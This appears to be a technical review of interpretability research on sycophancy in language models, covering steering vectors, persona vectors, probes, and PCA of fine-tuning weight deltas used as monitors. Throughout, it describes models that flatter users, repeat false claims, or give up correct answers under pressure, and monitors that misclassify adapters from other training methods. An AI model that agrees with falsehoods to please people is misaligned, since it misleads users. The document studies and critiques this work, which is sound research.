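In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used PCA on paired differences in hidden states as the basis of a method for controlling sycophancy, which they tested on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built 200 pairs of prompts from the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Every prompt states the answer the user favours and ends with "Answer: (A)". The two prompts in a pair list the options in different orders, so that A is the user's answer in one and the model's original answer in the other. Because both prompts end with the same letter, the letter can't cause the difference in their hidden states.

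Chen and colleagues subtract the average difference μ, apply PCA, and keep the top 100 or 150 components. During generation, they split each hidden state h, after subtracting μ, into a part z inside this subspace and a part r outside it. They then rescale the two parts:

h(steered) = μ + β²z + βr

Setting β to 1 changes nothing. With β = 1.5, z grows by a factor of 2.25 and r by 1.5, so the part inside the subspace becomes 1.5 times as large relative to the rest. In the reported tests, values above 1 generally made the models more honest and values below 1 made them more sycophantic.

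The table compares this method with four others, with results averaged over three models and three data sets. The first two columns give the largest change in the sycophancy rate, in percentage points. The last column gives the rank correlation between the strength setting and the behaviour, which is 1 if every increase in strength moves the behaviour the intended way.

| Method | Largest fall | Largest rise | Rank correlation |
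|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-guided scaling | 15.4 | 14.5 | 0.92 |
| Adding the difference in means | 13.2 | 11.4 | −0.12 |
| Example conversations in the prompt | 13.4 | 5.0 | 0.46 |
| Rotating the hidden state | 2.0 | 13.2 | −0.29 |
| Conceptors (a soft projection) | 9.6 | 5.6 | −0.23 |

The main advantage of PCA-guided scaling is its predictability, since it reduces sycophancy only slightly more than adding the difference in means does at its best setting. But this predictability is fragile. The rank correlation fell to 0.18 with a different layer, to 0.09 with a different number of components, and to 0.32 with β^1.5 in place of β². On two sets of open-ended questions the correlation averaged 0.94, though with only 30 examples per configuration.

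It is also unclear why the method works. Centring removes the average difference between sycophantic and honest states, which the difference in means captures. Scaling has no built-in direction either, because it enlarges whatever component a hidden state already has in the subspace. The subspace is also not especially small, since 200 centred differences can span up to 199 dimensions. Chen and colleagues describe the effect but make no claim about the mechanism. Scaling a random subspace of the same size would be a useful control, but it is not among the ablations they describe.

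### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) connects the difference in means more directly to fine-tuning. A persona vector is a direction in hidden-state space for a character trait. An automated pipeline takes the trait's name and a short description, then generates prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that encourage its opposite. The model answers both sets of prompts, and the vector is the average hidden state for answers that show the trait minus the average for answers that don't.

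Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) use their own version of this method in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They combine 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction, which gives 100 answers per trait. A judge model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and they discard answers that score too low on either. They average the hidden states over all the tokens of each remaining answer, then subtract one group's mean from the other's.

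Anthropic used persona vectors to study how fine-tuning changes a model's character. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data sets that induce evil, sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). Some effects were unexpected. For example, a model trained on mistaken answers to maths questions showed all three traits.

For each fine-tune, one can compare the average hidden states of the two models on the same prompts and measure the shift along the persona vector v:

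shift = (h̄(fine-tuned) − h̄(start)) · v/‖v‖

Anthropic found that the shift in hidden states along a persona vector correlated strongly with how much the model expressed the corresponding trait after fine-tuning. A direction extracted without the fine-tuned model can therefore track a behaviour that fine-tuning introduced. The correlation alone doesn't show that the shift causes the behaviour. Data that induce several traits could also move the hidden states along several persona vectors, which would make it hard to match each vector to one trait.

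Moskvoretskii and colleagues found evidence that such directions exist long before fine-tuning. They extracted working persona vectors from OLMo-3-7B after only 0.22% of its pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints, including the one for sycophancy, also steered the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining.

Persona vectors can also help predict the effect of a data set before any training. For each prompt in the data, the researcher compares the training answer with the answer the starting model gives on its own:

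projection difference = average of (h(training answer) − h(own answer)) · v/‖v‖

A large positive value for sycophancy means that the training answers lie further along the vector than the model's own answers. Anthropic tested this measure on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real chatbot conversations. Compared with models trained on random samples, models trained on the samples with the highest values became more sycophantic, and those trained on the samples with the lowest values typically became less sycophantic. The pattern held even after a language model filtered out samples that openly showed the trait. Some requests for romantic role-play, for example, activated the sycophancy vector.

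### Steering during training

Subtracting the persona vector while the fine-tuned model generates text reduces the trait, but Anthropic found that it can also lower the model's MMLU score. Preventative steering instead adds the vector to the hidden states during fine-tuning, which pushes the model towards the unwanted trait, and stops adding it afterwards. If the added vector already makes sycophantic training answers more likely, the weight updates have less error to correct by making the model itself more sycophantic. Anthropic reports that this limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU.

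Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results with the same extraction pipeline in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. Across three models, fine-tuning on sycophantic or hallucinated answers raised trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. At the highest strength they tested, preventative steering lowered the sycophancy score to 28% on Llama-3.1-8B, 60% on Qwen2.5-7B and 76% on Qwen2.5-14B. MMLU scores varied by at most about two percentage points within each series of runs.

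Refusal of harmful requests also changed. Sycophancy steering lowered the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 20% to 14% on one benchmark but raised it from 8.2% to 11.9% on Llama. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with a different set of unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

Vectors built for other purposes can also reduce sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models with existing vectors for three roles: a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate. They measured how strongly the models preferred the answer that matched a user's stated philosophical opinion. On average, the role vectors reduced this preference 68% as much as a difference-in-means vector for sycophancy on Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much on Qwen 3 32B. Random vectors of the same length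 had almost no effect on Gemma but also reduced sycophancy on Qwen, so the Qwen result is weaker than the 98% suggests.

The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the sycophancy vector, with absolute cosines below 0.17. On Gemma, the small component they shared with it pointed, if anything, towards more sycophancy, so it can't explain why the role vectors worked.

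## Is sycophancy one direction or several?

As the role vectors show, finding one direction that reduces sycophancy doesn't rule out others. The word "sycophancy" also covers several behaviours, such as repeating a user's false claim, praising the user, or dropping a correct answer when the user objects. If these behaviours have different directions, two researchers looking for "the sycophancy subspace" could correctly identify unrelated subspaces.

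### Agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compare three behaviours: sycophantic agreement, in which the model repeats a false claim; genuine agreement, in which it repeats a true one; and sycophantic praise, in which it flatters the user whether or not the claim is right. They use nine data sets of simple arithmetic and factual statements, and keep only questions that the model answers correctly when the user states no view. For each behaviour, they compute the difference in means between the examples that show it and all the others in each data set, then use SVD to find the main direction that the nine results share.

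In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement almost coincide in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine falls to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rises somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction has a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer.

They then added each direction to the hidden states and measured all three behaviours. The table shows how many times larger the effect was on the intended behaviour than on the others.

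| Direction | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 23.1 | 26.3 | 6.8 |
| Genuine agreement | 17.2 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Sycophantic praise | 22.4 | 11.5 | 36.8 |

The starting rates inflate the ratios for the two kinds of agreement. Before steering, the model agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. A vector that made it agree more in general would therefore raise sycophantic agreement but not genuine agreement, which could not go any higher. Similarly, steering against genuine agreement could barely lower sycophantic agreement, which was already close to zero.

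A harder test, based on the TruthfulQA benchmark of common misconceptions, mostly avoids this. Of Qwen3-30B's 2,451 answers, 49.8% agreed with misinformation from the user and 5.8% agreed with a true claim. Subtracting the sycophantic-agreement direction lowered the first rate by 4.5 percentage points (9% of its starting value) and the second by 0.2 points (3%). Subtracting the genuine-agreement direction lowered the first by 0.2 points (0.4%) and the second by 0.9 points (16%). The two directions therefore have different effects, although a change of 0.2 points is only about five answers. The effects were small even at eight times the strength that worked on the simple data.

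### Two behaviours or two ingredients?

A cosine near zero between sycophantic and genuine agreement can arise even if nothing in the model is specific to sycophancy. Suppose the average hidden state is the sum of two perpendicular vectors. The first is a if the reply agrees with the user and −a if it disagrees. The second is t if the user's claim is true and −t if it is false.

| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
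|---|---|---|
| Reply agrees | a + t (genuine agreement) | a − t (sycophantic agreement) |
| Reply disagrees | −a + t (mistaken disagreement) | −a − t (correction) |

If all four cases are equally common, comparing sycophantic agreement with the other three gives a direction proportional to a − t. The same comparison for genuine agreement gives a + t. Their cosine is

(‖a‖² − ‖t‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖t‖²)

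In early layers, the model may not yet have computed whether the claim is true, so t is short and the cosine is close to 1. The cosine falls to 0.07 once t is 93% as long as a. One direction for agreement and one for truth can therefore reproduce the geometry that Vennemeyer and colleagues found.

They also removed the directions for one behaviour from the hidden states and tested whether they could still detect the others. In later layers, detection failed only for the behaviour whose directions they had removed. This also fits the two-part picture, because a − t and a + t are nearly perpendicular when a and t have similar lengths. Vennemeyer and colleagues are right that the results rule out a single agreement feature that accounts for everything. But the results don't show whether the natural pair of features is sycophantic and genuine agreement, or agreement and truth.

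Other evidence supports a separate truth signal. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, one small set of attention heads carried a signal that a statement was wrong, both when the model judged the statement on its own and when a user pressed it to agree. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed factual accuracy, which went from 69% to 70%.

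### Facts and opinions

Whether two kinds of sycophancy are separable also depends on the test. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares agreement with factual claims and with opinions. A linear probe distinguished the two with AUROCs of 99 to 100% in both Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. But it did equally well on non-sycophantic replies, so it may have detected only whether the conversation was about a fact or an opinion.

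Steering directions transferred between factual and opinion sycophancy much better in Gemma than in Llama. In Gemma, directions used in their own domain changed the sycophancy rate by up to 68 points for facts and 80 for opinions, and the largest changes in transfer tests between domains were 64 and 82 points. In Llama, the changes were 22 and 59 points within a domain but only 11 and 19 across domains. The two kinds of sycophancy in Gemma therefore respond to largely the same intervention, even though they are perfectly separable.

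### A shared direction with smaller parts

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by apparent motive. They gave Gemma-2-9B three system prompts describing a person who agrees out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict, and a fourth, neutral prompt describing a balanced, honest person. Under each prompt, the model responded to the same 948 situations involving social pressure. To measure the shift for each kind of sycophancy, they subtracted the hidden state under the neutral prompt from the hidden state under the sycophantic prompt for each situation.

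From layer 14 onwards, a linear probe separated the three modes perfectly. The written replies were much harder to distinguish. When GPT-4o-mini had to pick which of five prompts (these four and an anti-sycophancy one) had produced a reply, it was right 57.8% of the time.

The modes also have a lot in common. At layer 18, the cosines between their average shifts ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. Jain and colleagues applied PCA to each mode's shifts and compared the subspaces using principal angles. The top directions were nearly parallel across all three modes and held about 40% of the variance, while the modes differed in weaker components. A single steering vector would mostly capture the shared part, which may be why one vector can reduce sycophancy without distinguishing its forms.

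A probe can easily separate three modes perfectly when their system prompts use different words. As a control, Jain and colleagues wrote situations without a persona, and a new probe still separated the modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. However, the situations differed in content: one group involved a vulnerable friend, another a chance of promotion, and the third a hostile colleague. A better test is to apply the probe from the persona prompts to the new situations. After they standardised each data set separately, that probe reached 81.7% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 33% for guessing. The cosines between the two sets of average directions were only 0.08 to 0.12, so the match is partial.

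### When injecting works but removing doesn't

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the PCA directions cause the behaviour. To inject a mode, they ran the neutral prompt and added the part of that mode's average shift that lies in its top k directions. The injection score is the fraction of the full behavioural shift that this addition recovered.

To remove a mode, they ran the persona prompt and projected the mode's top k directions out of the hidden state at the last token. They measured the effect on the next-token probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The removal score is 0 if removing the directions has no more effect than removing random ones, and 1 if it has as much effect as setting the layer's whole output to zero. The ± values are standard deviations.

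| Mode | Inject 8, layer 18 | Inject 32, layer 18 | Remove 32, layer 18 | Remove 32, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.86 ± 2.30 | 0.77 ± 1.38 | 0.0008 | 0.063 |
| Approval | 0.98 ± 0.34 | 0.77 ± 0.24 | 0.0016 | 0.008 |
| Conflict avoidance | 0.40 ± 2.32 | 0.55 ± 2.01 | 0.0025 | 0.012 |

The injection results are reliable only for approval, since those for the other two modes varied very widely. Still, injecting the directions recovered much of the shift, while removing them changed the predictions by less than 7% on this scale.

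Both results can hold if the model stores the information redundantly. Suppose two signals, s₁ and s₂, each push the model towards agreeing, and it agrees whenever s₁ + s₂ is at least 1. In a neutral run both are 0, and in a sycophantic run both are 1. Adding 1 to s₁ in the neutral run makes the model agree. Setting s₁ to 0 in the sycophantic run leaves s₂ = 1, so the model still agrees. The first signal is sufficient but not necessary, and a researcher who tested only adding s₁ could mistake it for the whole mechanism.

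In this experiment, the second copy may be in the prompt, because the removal affected only the last token and later attention layers could attend to the persona description again. There was little sign of a second copy at the last token itself. After Jain and colleagues removed only ten directions at layer 18, a probe correctly identified the warmth mode 41% of the time, approval 29% and conflict avoidance 31%. The average, 34%, is about chance for three modes.

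The removal score may also understate the directions' importance, because setting a whole layer to zero damages much more than sycophancy. In another of their experiments, silencing ten attention heads in the warmth mode gave a KL divergence of 0.070, which was 4.4% of the effect of zeroing a full layer, so the full effect is about 1.6. Near the end of the model, the warmth and neutral runs differ in their predictions by only about 0.11. If these figures carry over to the removal test, turning a warmth run completely into a neutral one would score only about 0.07, and the measured score at layer 22 was 0.063. This is a rough estimate that combines different experiments, but it shows that a score below 7% doesn't necessarily mean 93% of the sycophancy survives. Counting how often the model still gives in after the removal would measure directly how much survives.

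### Attention heads or one MLP matrix?

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) study a narrower behaviour, in which a model answers correctly and then switches to a wrong answer after the user says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained logistic probes on the residual stream, the MLP outputs and individual attention heads, then steered the model along the probes' normal vectors. The table gives the share of initially correct TruthfulQA answers that the model abandoned.

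| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Random direction, MLP | 42.6% | 44.7% |

Only the attention heads clearly did better than random directions. The residual-stream probe reached 99.6% accuracy on Gemma but was useless for steering. It may have detected the apology that often accompanies a switch ("You are absolutely correct to question me!"). The choice of estimator may also explain the failure, since Sadeghi and Becker found that the best detectors can steer much worse than the difference in means. The table therefore doesn't rule out a useful direction in the residual stream.

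The heads that Genadi and colleagues identified pay most attention to the user's objection and the model's own apology. Their directions had an average cosine of −0.22 with a known set of "truthful" directions. Steering along the truthful directions made answers more accurate but did little to stop the model from abandoning correct ones. Resisting an objection therefore seems partly separate from answering accurately.

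Noël (2026), in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, places the behaviour in the MLP weights instead. He reports that in ten of eleven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the top singular subspace of a single MLP matrix mediates forced-choice sycophancy, where the model must pick one of a fixed set of answers. His companion paper, *Belief Without Justification*, reports that shrinking the dominant direction lowered the sycophancy rate by 31 to 77 points, and amplifying it raised the rate by 18 points on neutral inputs. In the eleventh model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, sycophancy was spread across the singular directions and the edit failed. Shrinking the dominant direction strongly also affected the models' other abilities.

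Noël decomposes the model's own weights W, not a weight delta. The top singular direction of W may have existed before fine-tuning, which usually changes the weights only slightly. For the top pair of singular vectors of W, the singular value splits exactly into two parts:

σ₁ = u₁ᵀW(start)v₁ + u₁ᵀΔWv₁

The second term is fine-tuning's contribution. If it is small, the direction could still control sycophancy in the finished model, but decomposing ΔW would be unlikely to find it.

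Forced-choice tests are also hard to interpret because a model can favour a letter or label regardless of the question. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that base models asked to judge personal conflicts give the same label almost every time. If an edit made a model always choose A on a balanced two-option test, it would agree with the user half the time. Agreement could therefore fall from 90% to 50% without any change in how the model responds to users. Always choosing A can't explain a 77-point fall on such a test, because agreement would have to end at 23% or lower, but it could explain some of the smaller falls.

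These claims about location are compatible. Genadi and colleagues tested whether a model keeps its answer after an objection, while Noël tested how it chooses among fixed options. Even for a single behaviour, attention heads could carry the user's opinion to the final token and an MLP could then turn it into agreement, so intervening at either point would change the behaviour.

### What does post-training add?

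How much sycophancy a weight delta contains depends on how sycophantic the starting model already was. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. Both versions get identical prompts, so only the weights differ. Each prompt asks a multiple-choice question and may include a misleading cue, such as an answer the user suggests. The Qwen base model already follows such cues about as often as the tuned models do.

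*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) summarises two further results from that comparison. A probe on a base model's hidden states can predict which answers the tuned model will change, and in OLMo-2 the directions for the cues are largely in place after supervised fine-tuning. The probe may work because the base model's hidden states show which questions are difficult, and the tuned model may give in on those questions. The probe's success therefore does not necessarily mean that the base model is sycophantic.

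*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) argues that post-training adjusts a mechanism built during pretraining. With plain-text prompts, the base version of OLMo-2-7B gave in to a cue 33% of the time and the tuned version 43%, on questions that both had answered correctly without it. In chat format, the rates were 19% and 77%, but on only 31 questions. Depending on the format, a researcher could conclude that tuning added a little sycophancy or a lot.

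The paper also tests a set of attention heads by patching, which means replacing their outputs with values from another run. This reversed 15.6% of the changed answers in Gemma, compared with 1.3 to 7.1% for random sets of heads. In Llama it reversed 4 of 56, one more than the best random set. When the cue gave the text of a wrong answer instead of its letter, patching reversed 20% in Gemma and 15% in Llama, compared with averages of 3.7% and 0.3% for random heads. These heads contribute to the behaviour, but patching them does not reverse most of the changed answers.

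Different forms of sycophancy also seem to appear at different stages of training. In one study described in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, OLMo-2 began to follow suggested answers within a few billion tokens of pretraining. In another, base models largely did not give up a correct answer after a bare challenge, whereas post-trained models did. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, supervised fine-tuning of SmolLM3-3B raised the share of answers that validated the user on open-ended questions from 19% to 81%, but the share that accepted the user's framing rose only from 83% to 91%. (These are shares of the answers that the analysis retained, which were 78% of those from before fine-tuning and 99% of those from after.) A delta between two stages could therefore contain much of what produces one form of sycophancy and little of what produces another.

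The evidence is weaker when training directly pushes a model to become more or less sycophantic. *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, a Stanford student project by Carneiro, compared two measures during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its answers. One was a language model's score for how deferential each response was, and the other was the hidden state's position along a persona vector. The two measures disagreed on the same responses, consistently across seeds, and adding both to the reward in the simplest way didn't resolve the disagreement. Carneiro stresses that the effects were small and came from one base model and one task. The disagreement is a reason not to define sycophancy by a persona vector alone, though it doesn't show which measure was right.

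### Choosing a definition before comparing subspaces

For the running example, a suitable definition of sycophancy is repeating a user's false factual claim despite answering the same question correctly when the user states no view. This excludes praise, agreement with opinions, and errors from ignorance. The experimenter also has to decide whether the user makes the claim with the question or as an objection to the model's first answer, and whether the model answers in its own words or picks a multiple-choice option.

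Even then, the direction depends on what the sycophantic replies are compared with. In the two-part picture, subtracting corrections of false claims from sycophantic agreement gives

(a − t) − (−a − t) = 2a

which is pure agreement. Subtracting genuine agreement instead gives

(a − t) − (a + t) = −2t

which only marks the claim as false. Both differences use the same sycophantic replies, and someone could reasonably call either one "the sycophancy direction", yet they are perpendicular.

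With all four cases, the experimenter can look for something specific to sycophancy. They subtract corrections from sycophantic agreement and mistaken disagreement from genuine agreement, then subtract the second result from the first. If the effects of agreement and truth simply add, this gives 2a − 2a = 0, where a is the contribution of agreement. A remainder that recurs on new topics would be evidence of a component that neither agreement nor truth explains.

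The comparison in the weights has to contrast the same behaviours as the comparison in the hidden states. If one model is fine-tuned to agree with false claims and another to correct them, the difference between their weight deltas corresponds to the 2a comparison, and the first model may have learned to agree with everything. That difference should then be compared with the hidden-state direction between agreeing with false claims and correcting them. A probe that separates sycophantic from genuine agreement measures a different distinction, so a low overlap between its direction and the weight direction would not show whether the two methods agree.

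## Do weight PCA and hidden-state probes find the same direction?

Paul made the most direct comparison so far by applying both methods to the same adapters. PCA of the weight deltas and linear probes on the hidden states each separated two kinds of training perfectly, but their directions seemed unrelated. He concluded that weights and hidden states carry independent signals. However, his adapters don't include a working sycophantic model. A more basic problem is that the vectors he compared don't share a coordinate system.

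### One set of adapters, two methods

The training data came from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic data set of paired answers in which human raters marked the one they preferred. Some pairs are about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. Paul swapped the labels before training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), so the model learned to prefer the answer the raters had rejected.

| Adapters | Number | How he made them |
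|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, varied seeds |
| Harmful preferences | 8 | DPO on swapped harmlessness pairs, 50 to 2,000 steps |
| Unhelpful preferences | 6 | DPO on swapped helpfulness pairs, 50 to 2,000 steps |
| Refusal steering | 6 | Hidden-state differences written into the weights |
| Sycophancy steering | 4 | Hidden-state differences written into the weights |
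| Pilot study | 4 | DPO |

PC1 explained 20.6% of the variance, separated harmful from unhelpful preferences perfectly, and had almost no correlation with the number of training steps (−0.06). PC2 did correlate with the number of steps (0.59), but it separated the two kinds of preference barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 55%. These results contradict the prediction Paul registered before making the main set, which was that the length of training would dominate the PCA.

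Paul's results section gives 18 adapters, but his methods section gives 14. The reported p-values, 0.83 for PC1 and 0.01 for PC2, fit 18 adapters better, since 14 would give about 0.85 and 0.03. So the PCA probably included the four pilot adapters, although Paul says he left them out of his primary analyses. PC1's share of the variance is about 3.5 times the 5.9% expected from 18 unrelated runs.

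The meaning of the separation on PC1 is less clear. The 14 main DPO adapters all used the same seed, and each was trained on only 200 examples. At eight examples per step, 2,000 steps go through those examples 80 times. Runs with the same seed and examples start from the same random A matrix and probably see the examples in the same order, so a long run may partly repeat a short one. If all the runs on each data set were near copies, there would in effect be only two independent runs, and PC1 would separate them whatever the data sets contained. PC1's modest share of the variance suggests that the runs were not that similar. Still, a useful control would be to train two groups on different samples of the same harmlessness pairs and see whether PC1 separates those too.

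Results from a single seed also may not hold for a new one. Nikolich and colleagues found that deltas from different seeds can be nearly perpendicular, so PC1 from one seed might not sort adapters trained with another.

### The classifier that failed on steering

Paul also trained classifiers on summaries of each delta: its size, the spread of its singular values, and the cosines between its leading write directions and those of an average healthy adapter. The classifiers separated every pair of categories he tested, with an AUROC of 100%.

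For most of those pairs, the training method differed as well as the objective. The healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning with varied seeds, while the harmful and unhelpful ones came from DPO with one seed. The experiment included no adapter trained by DPO on the original, unswapped preferences, so a classifier could separate healthy from harmful adapters by detecting DPO alone.

Only the comparison between harmful and unhelpful preferences keeps the method fixed, and its test set had five adapters. The query matrices alone gave an AUROC of 50%, and the value matrices gave 83%. If the adapters were three of one kind and two of the other, these scores correspond to three and five correctly ranked pairs out of six. Paul suggests that the query matrices show that something changed and the value matrices show what changed. A difference of two pairs is weak evidence for this, and he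 acknowledges that the confidence intervals are very wide.

A classifier trained to distinguish healthy adapters from DPO adapters then failed on the steering adapters, giving every one a lower drift score than every DPO adapter, for an AUROC of 0%. Paul concludes that DPO and steering move the weights in opposite directions from the healthy average, but AUROC depends only on how the scores rank. If the healthy adapters scored 0.001, the steering adapters 0.5 and the DPO adapters 0.999, the AUROC between steering and DPO would also be 0%, without the two methods moving the weights in opposite directions. The steering adapters also produced incoherent text, and Paul notes that their faulty construction may have caused the failure. At the least, a monitor calibrated on one training method can't be trusted on another.

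The weights were somewhat related to behaviour. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, adapters with harmful preferences complied 26.6% of the time, compared with 15.3% for unhelpful preferences and 11.2% for healthy adapters. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's drift score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance, mostly because healthy and DPO adapters differed on both.

None of this transfers to sycophancy. In the pilot study, a test with 15 sycophancy scenarios had an AUROC of 8.3% for distinguishing four DPO adapters from three healthy ones, ranking only one of the 12 pairs as expected. According to Paul, training a measurably sycophantic adapter would require preference data that separate agreeableness from honesty, which no public data set provides.

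### Vectors without shared coordinates

Paul trained a linear probe on the hidden states at each layer to identify the training objective, and every probe reached 100% accuracy. He doesn't say whether he tested the probes on adapters they weren't trained on. If he didn't, a probe could succeed by recognising individual adapters, since each one shifts the hidden states in its own way.

He then compared each layer's probe normal with the leading write directions of the deltas at that layer. The mean cosine was 0.015 and the maximum was 0.098.

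This comparison leaves out PC1. PC1 and the probe normal both describe a difference between two groups of adapters, whereas the write directions of one delta describe everything that one adapter learned, including what both groups learned. The cosines could therefore be small even if PC1 and the probes had found the same thing.

The coordinates don't match either. A hidden state in Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 entries. The value matrix produces only 1,024 numbers, 128 for each of eight heads. Paul's own total of about 352 million weights per delta confirms this:

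28 × (3,072 × 3,072 + 1,024 × 3,072) = 352,321,536

A vector with 1,024 entries has no cosine with one that has 3,072, and he doesn't explain how he handled the value matrices.

The query matrix produces 3,072 numbers, but the match is a coincidence. These numbers are the queries of 24 attention heads, 128 per head, and the model uses them only to determine which tokens each head attends to.

Padding the shorter vectors wouldn't help, because the coordinates inside a head are arbitrary. Take any rotation R of a head's 128 value coordinates. Multiplying its value matrix by R and the matching part of the output matrix by R⁻¹ leaves the model exactly as it was:

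W_O·W_V = (W_O·R⁻¹)(R·W_V)

The rotation R leaves every hidden state and every probe normal unchanged. But the delta of the value matrix becomes R·ΔW_V, so each write direction u becomes Ru and its cosine with any fixed vector changes. Since this cosine can change while the model stays the same, it doesn't measure a property of the model. The same argument applies to queries and keys, although the model's position encoding allows fewer rotations there.

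The reported values are also close to what unrelated vectors would give. For random vectors in 3,072 dimensions, the average absolute cosine is √(2/(3,072π)), or 0.0144. The largest of ten thousand such cosines would be about 0.07, or about 0.12 in the 1,024 dimensions of the value outputs. Both reported figures are therefore unsurprising for vectors in different coordinates, whether or not the two methods found the same change in the model.

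Paul considers the low cosines unsurprising, because many layers of computation separate a change in the weights from its effect on later hidden states. I agree, but then the low cosines can't also be evidence that the two signals are independent. He also suggests that weight and hidden-state monitors are unlikely to share blind spots, but both methods classified the DPO objectives perfectly, so there are no mistakes to compare.

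### A comparison that works

A delta affects the hidden states only through what it adds to a matrix's output, which is ΔW·x for an input x. In the notation of the singular value decomposition, the movement along a hidden-state direction n is

n·(ΔWx) = σ₁(v₁·x)(u₁·n) + σ₂(v₂·x)(u₂·n) + …

This holds as stated only for the two matrices that write into the residual stream (attention output and last MLP). For these matrices, the cosine between u and n is meaningful.

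The top write direction of the weight change ΔW can differ from the direction in which the update changes hidden states, because how much each part of ΔW contributes depends on the inputs. Suppose ΔW multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, and a typical input is (0.1, 2). The top write direction is (1, 0), but the update adds (0.3, 2). A probe that matched this change perfectly would have a cosine of only 0.15 with the top write direction.

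A value matrix needs one more step, because its output passes through W_O. If the attention pattern stays the same, head h adds

W_O,h · ΔW_V,h · (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …)

to the residual stream, where a₁, a₂ and so on are the head's attention weights on the tokens. The write directions of the product W_O,h·ΔW_V,h have 3,072 entries and use the right coordinates. Rotating the head's value coordinates no longer matters, since R and R⁻¹ cancel.

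A query matrix has no such write direction. Changing the queries changes the attention weights, so what the head adds depends on the other tokens. Its read directions are comparable, however. The layer first divides the hidden state h by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain g. The update therefore responds to

v·x = (g⊙v)·h / rms(h)

where ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The vector to compare with a probe normal is g⊙v, and the probe has to come from the hidden states just before the layer.

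| Part of the delta | Vector to compare | Hidden states to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output and last MLP matrix | u | After the matrix writes |
| Value matrix | Write directions of W_O,h·ΔW_V,h | After attention writes |
| Query, key, value and first MLP matrices | g⊙v | Before the layer reads |
| Whole delta | Measured shift in hidden states | Any layer |

A probe can match an update's read direction without matching its write direction. For example, if an update detects false claims and pushes the model to agree with them, a probe for false claims would match only the read direction. Comparing the probe with the write direction would show no match, even though the update depends on the signal the probe detects.

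The measured shift between the starting and fine-tuned models is the simplest choice for a whole delta. Both models must process the same text. If each wrote its own answers, the shift would also include the difference between those answers.

It also gives a way to bring PC1 into hidden-state space. If small changes in the weights have roughly linear effects, moving along PC1 shifts the hidden states by

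shift(PC1) ≈ (a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ) / √λ

where sᵢ is the measured shift of run i, and the aᵢ and λ are the eigenvector entries and eigenvalue from the PCA. With 18 adapters, Paul could have made this comparison by running each one on the same text. The natural partner for it is the difference in means between the two groups, since a probe normal also adjusts for how the hidden states scatter.

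### How a fine-tune shifts the hidden states

A LoRA adapter can shift hidden states along nearly the same line for different tokens. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) measured this shift, ΔW·x, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They trained Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the risky option, or predicting the outputs of a function known only by a code name. Each adapter changed only the last MLP matrix of one layer and had rank 64, so its shifts could span 64 dimensions. They then computed ΔW·x for 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the cosines between these 40 vectors were close to 1 in absolute value, which means the vectors lay along almost the same line.

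They averaged these vectors over the training example and added the result to the original model as a constant. This reproduced some of the new behaviour, though less reliably than the adapter did. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) similarly reports that, in image and video generators, fixed steering vectors did about as well as a LoRA adapter with the same number of parameters.

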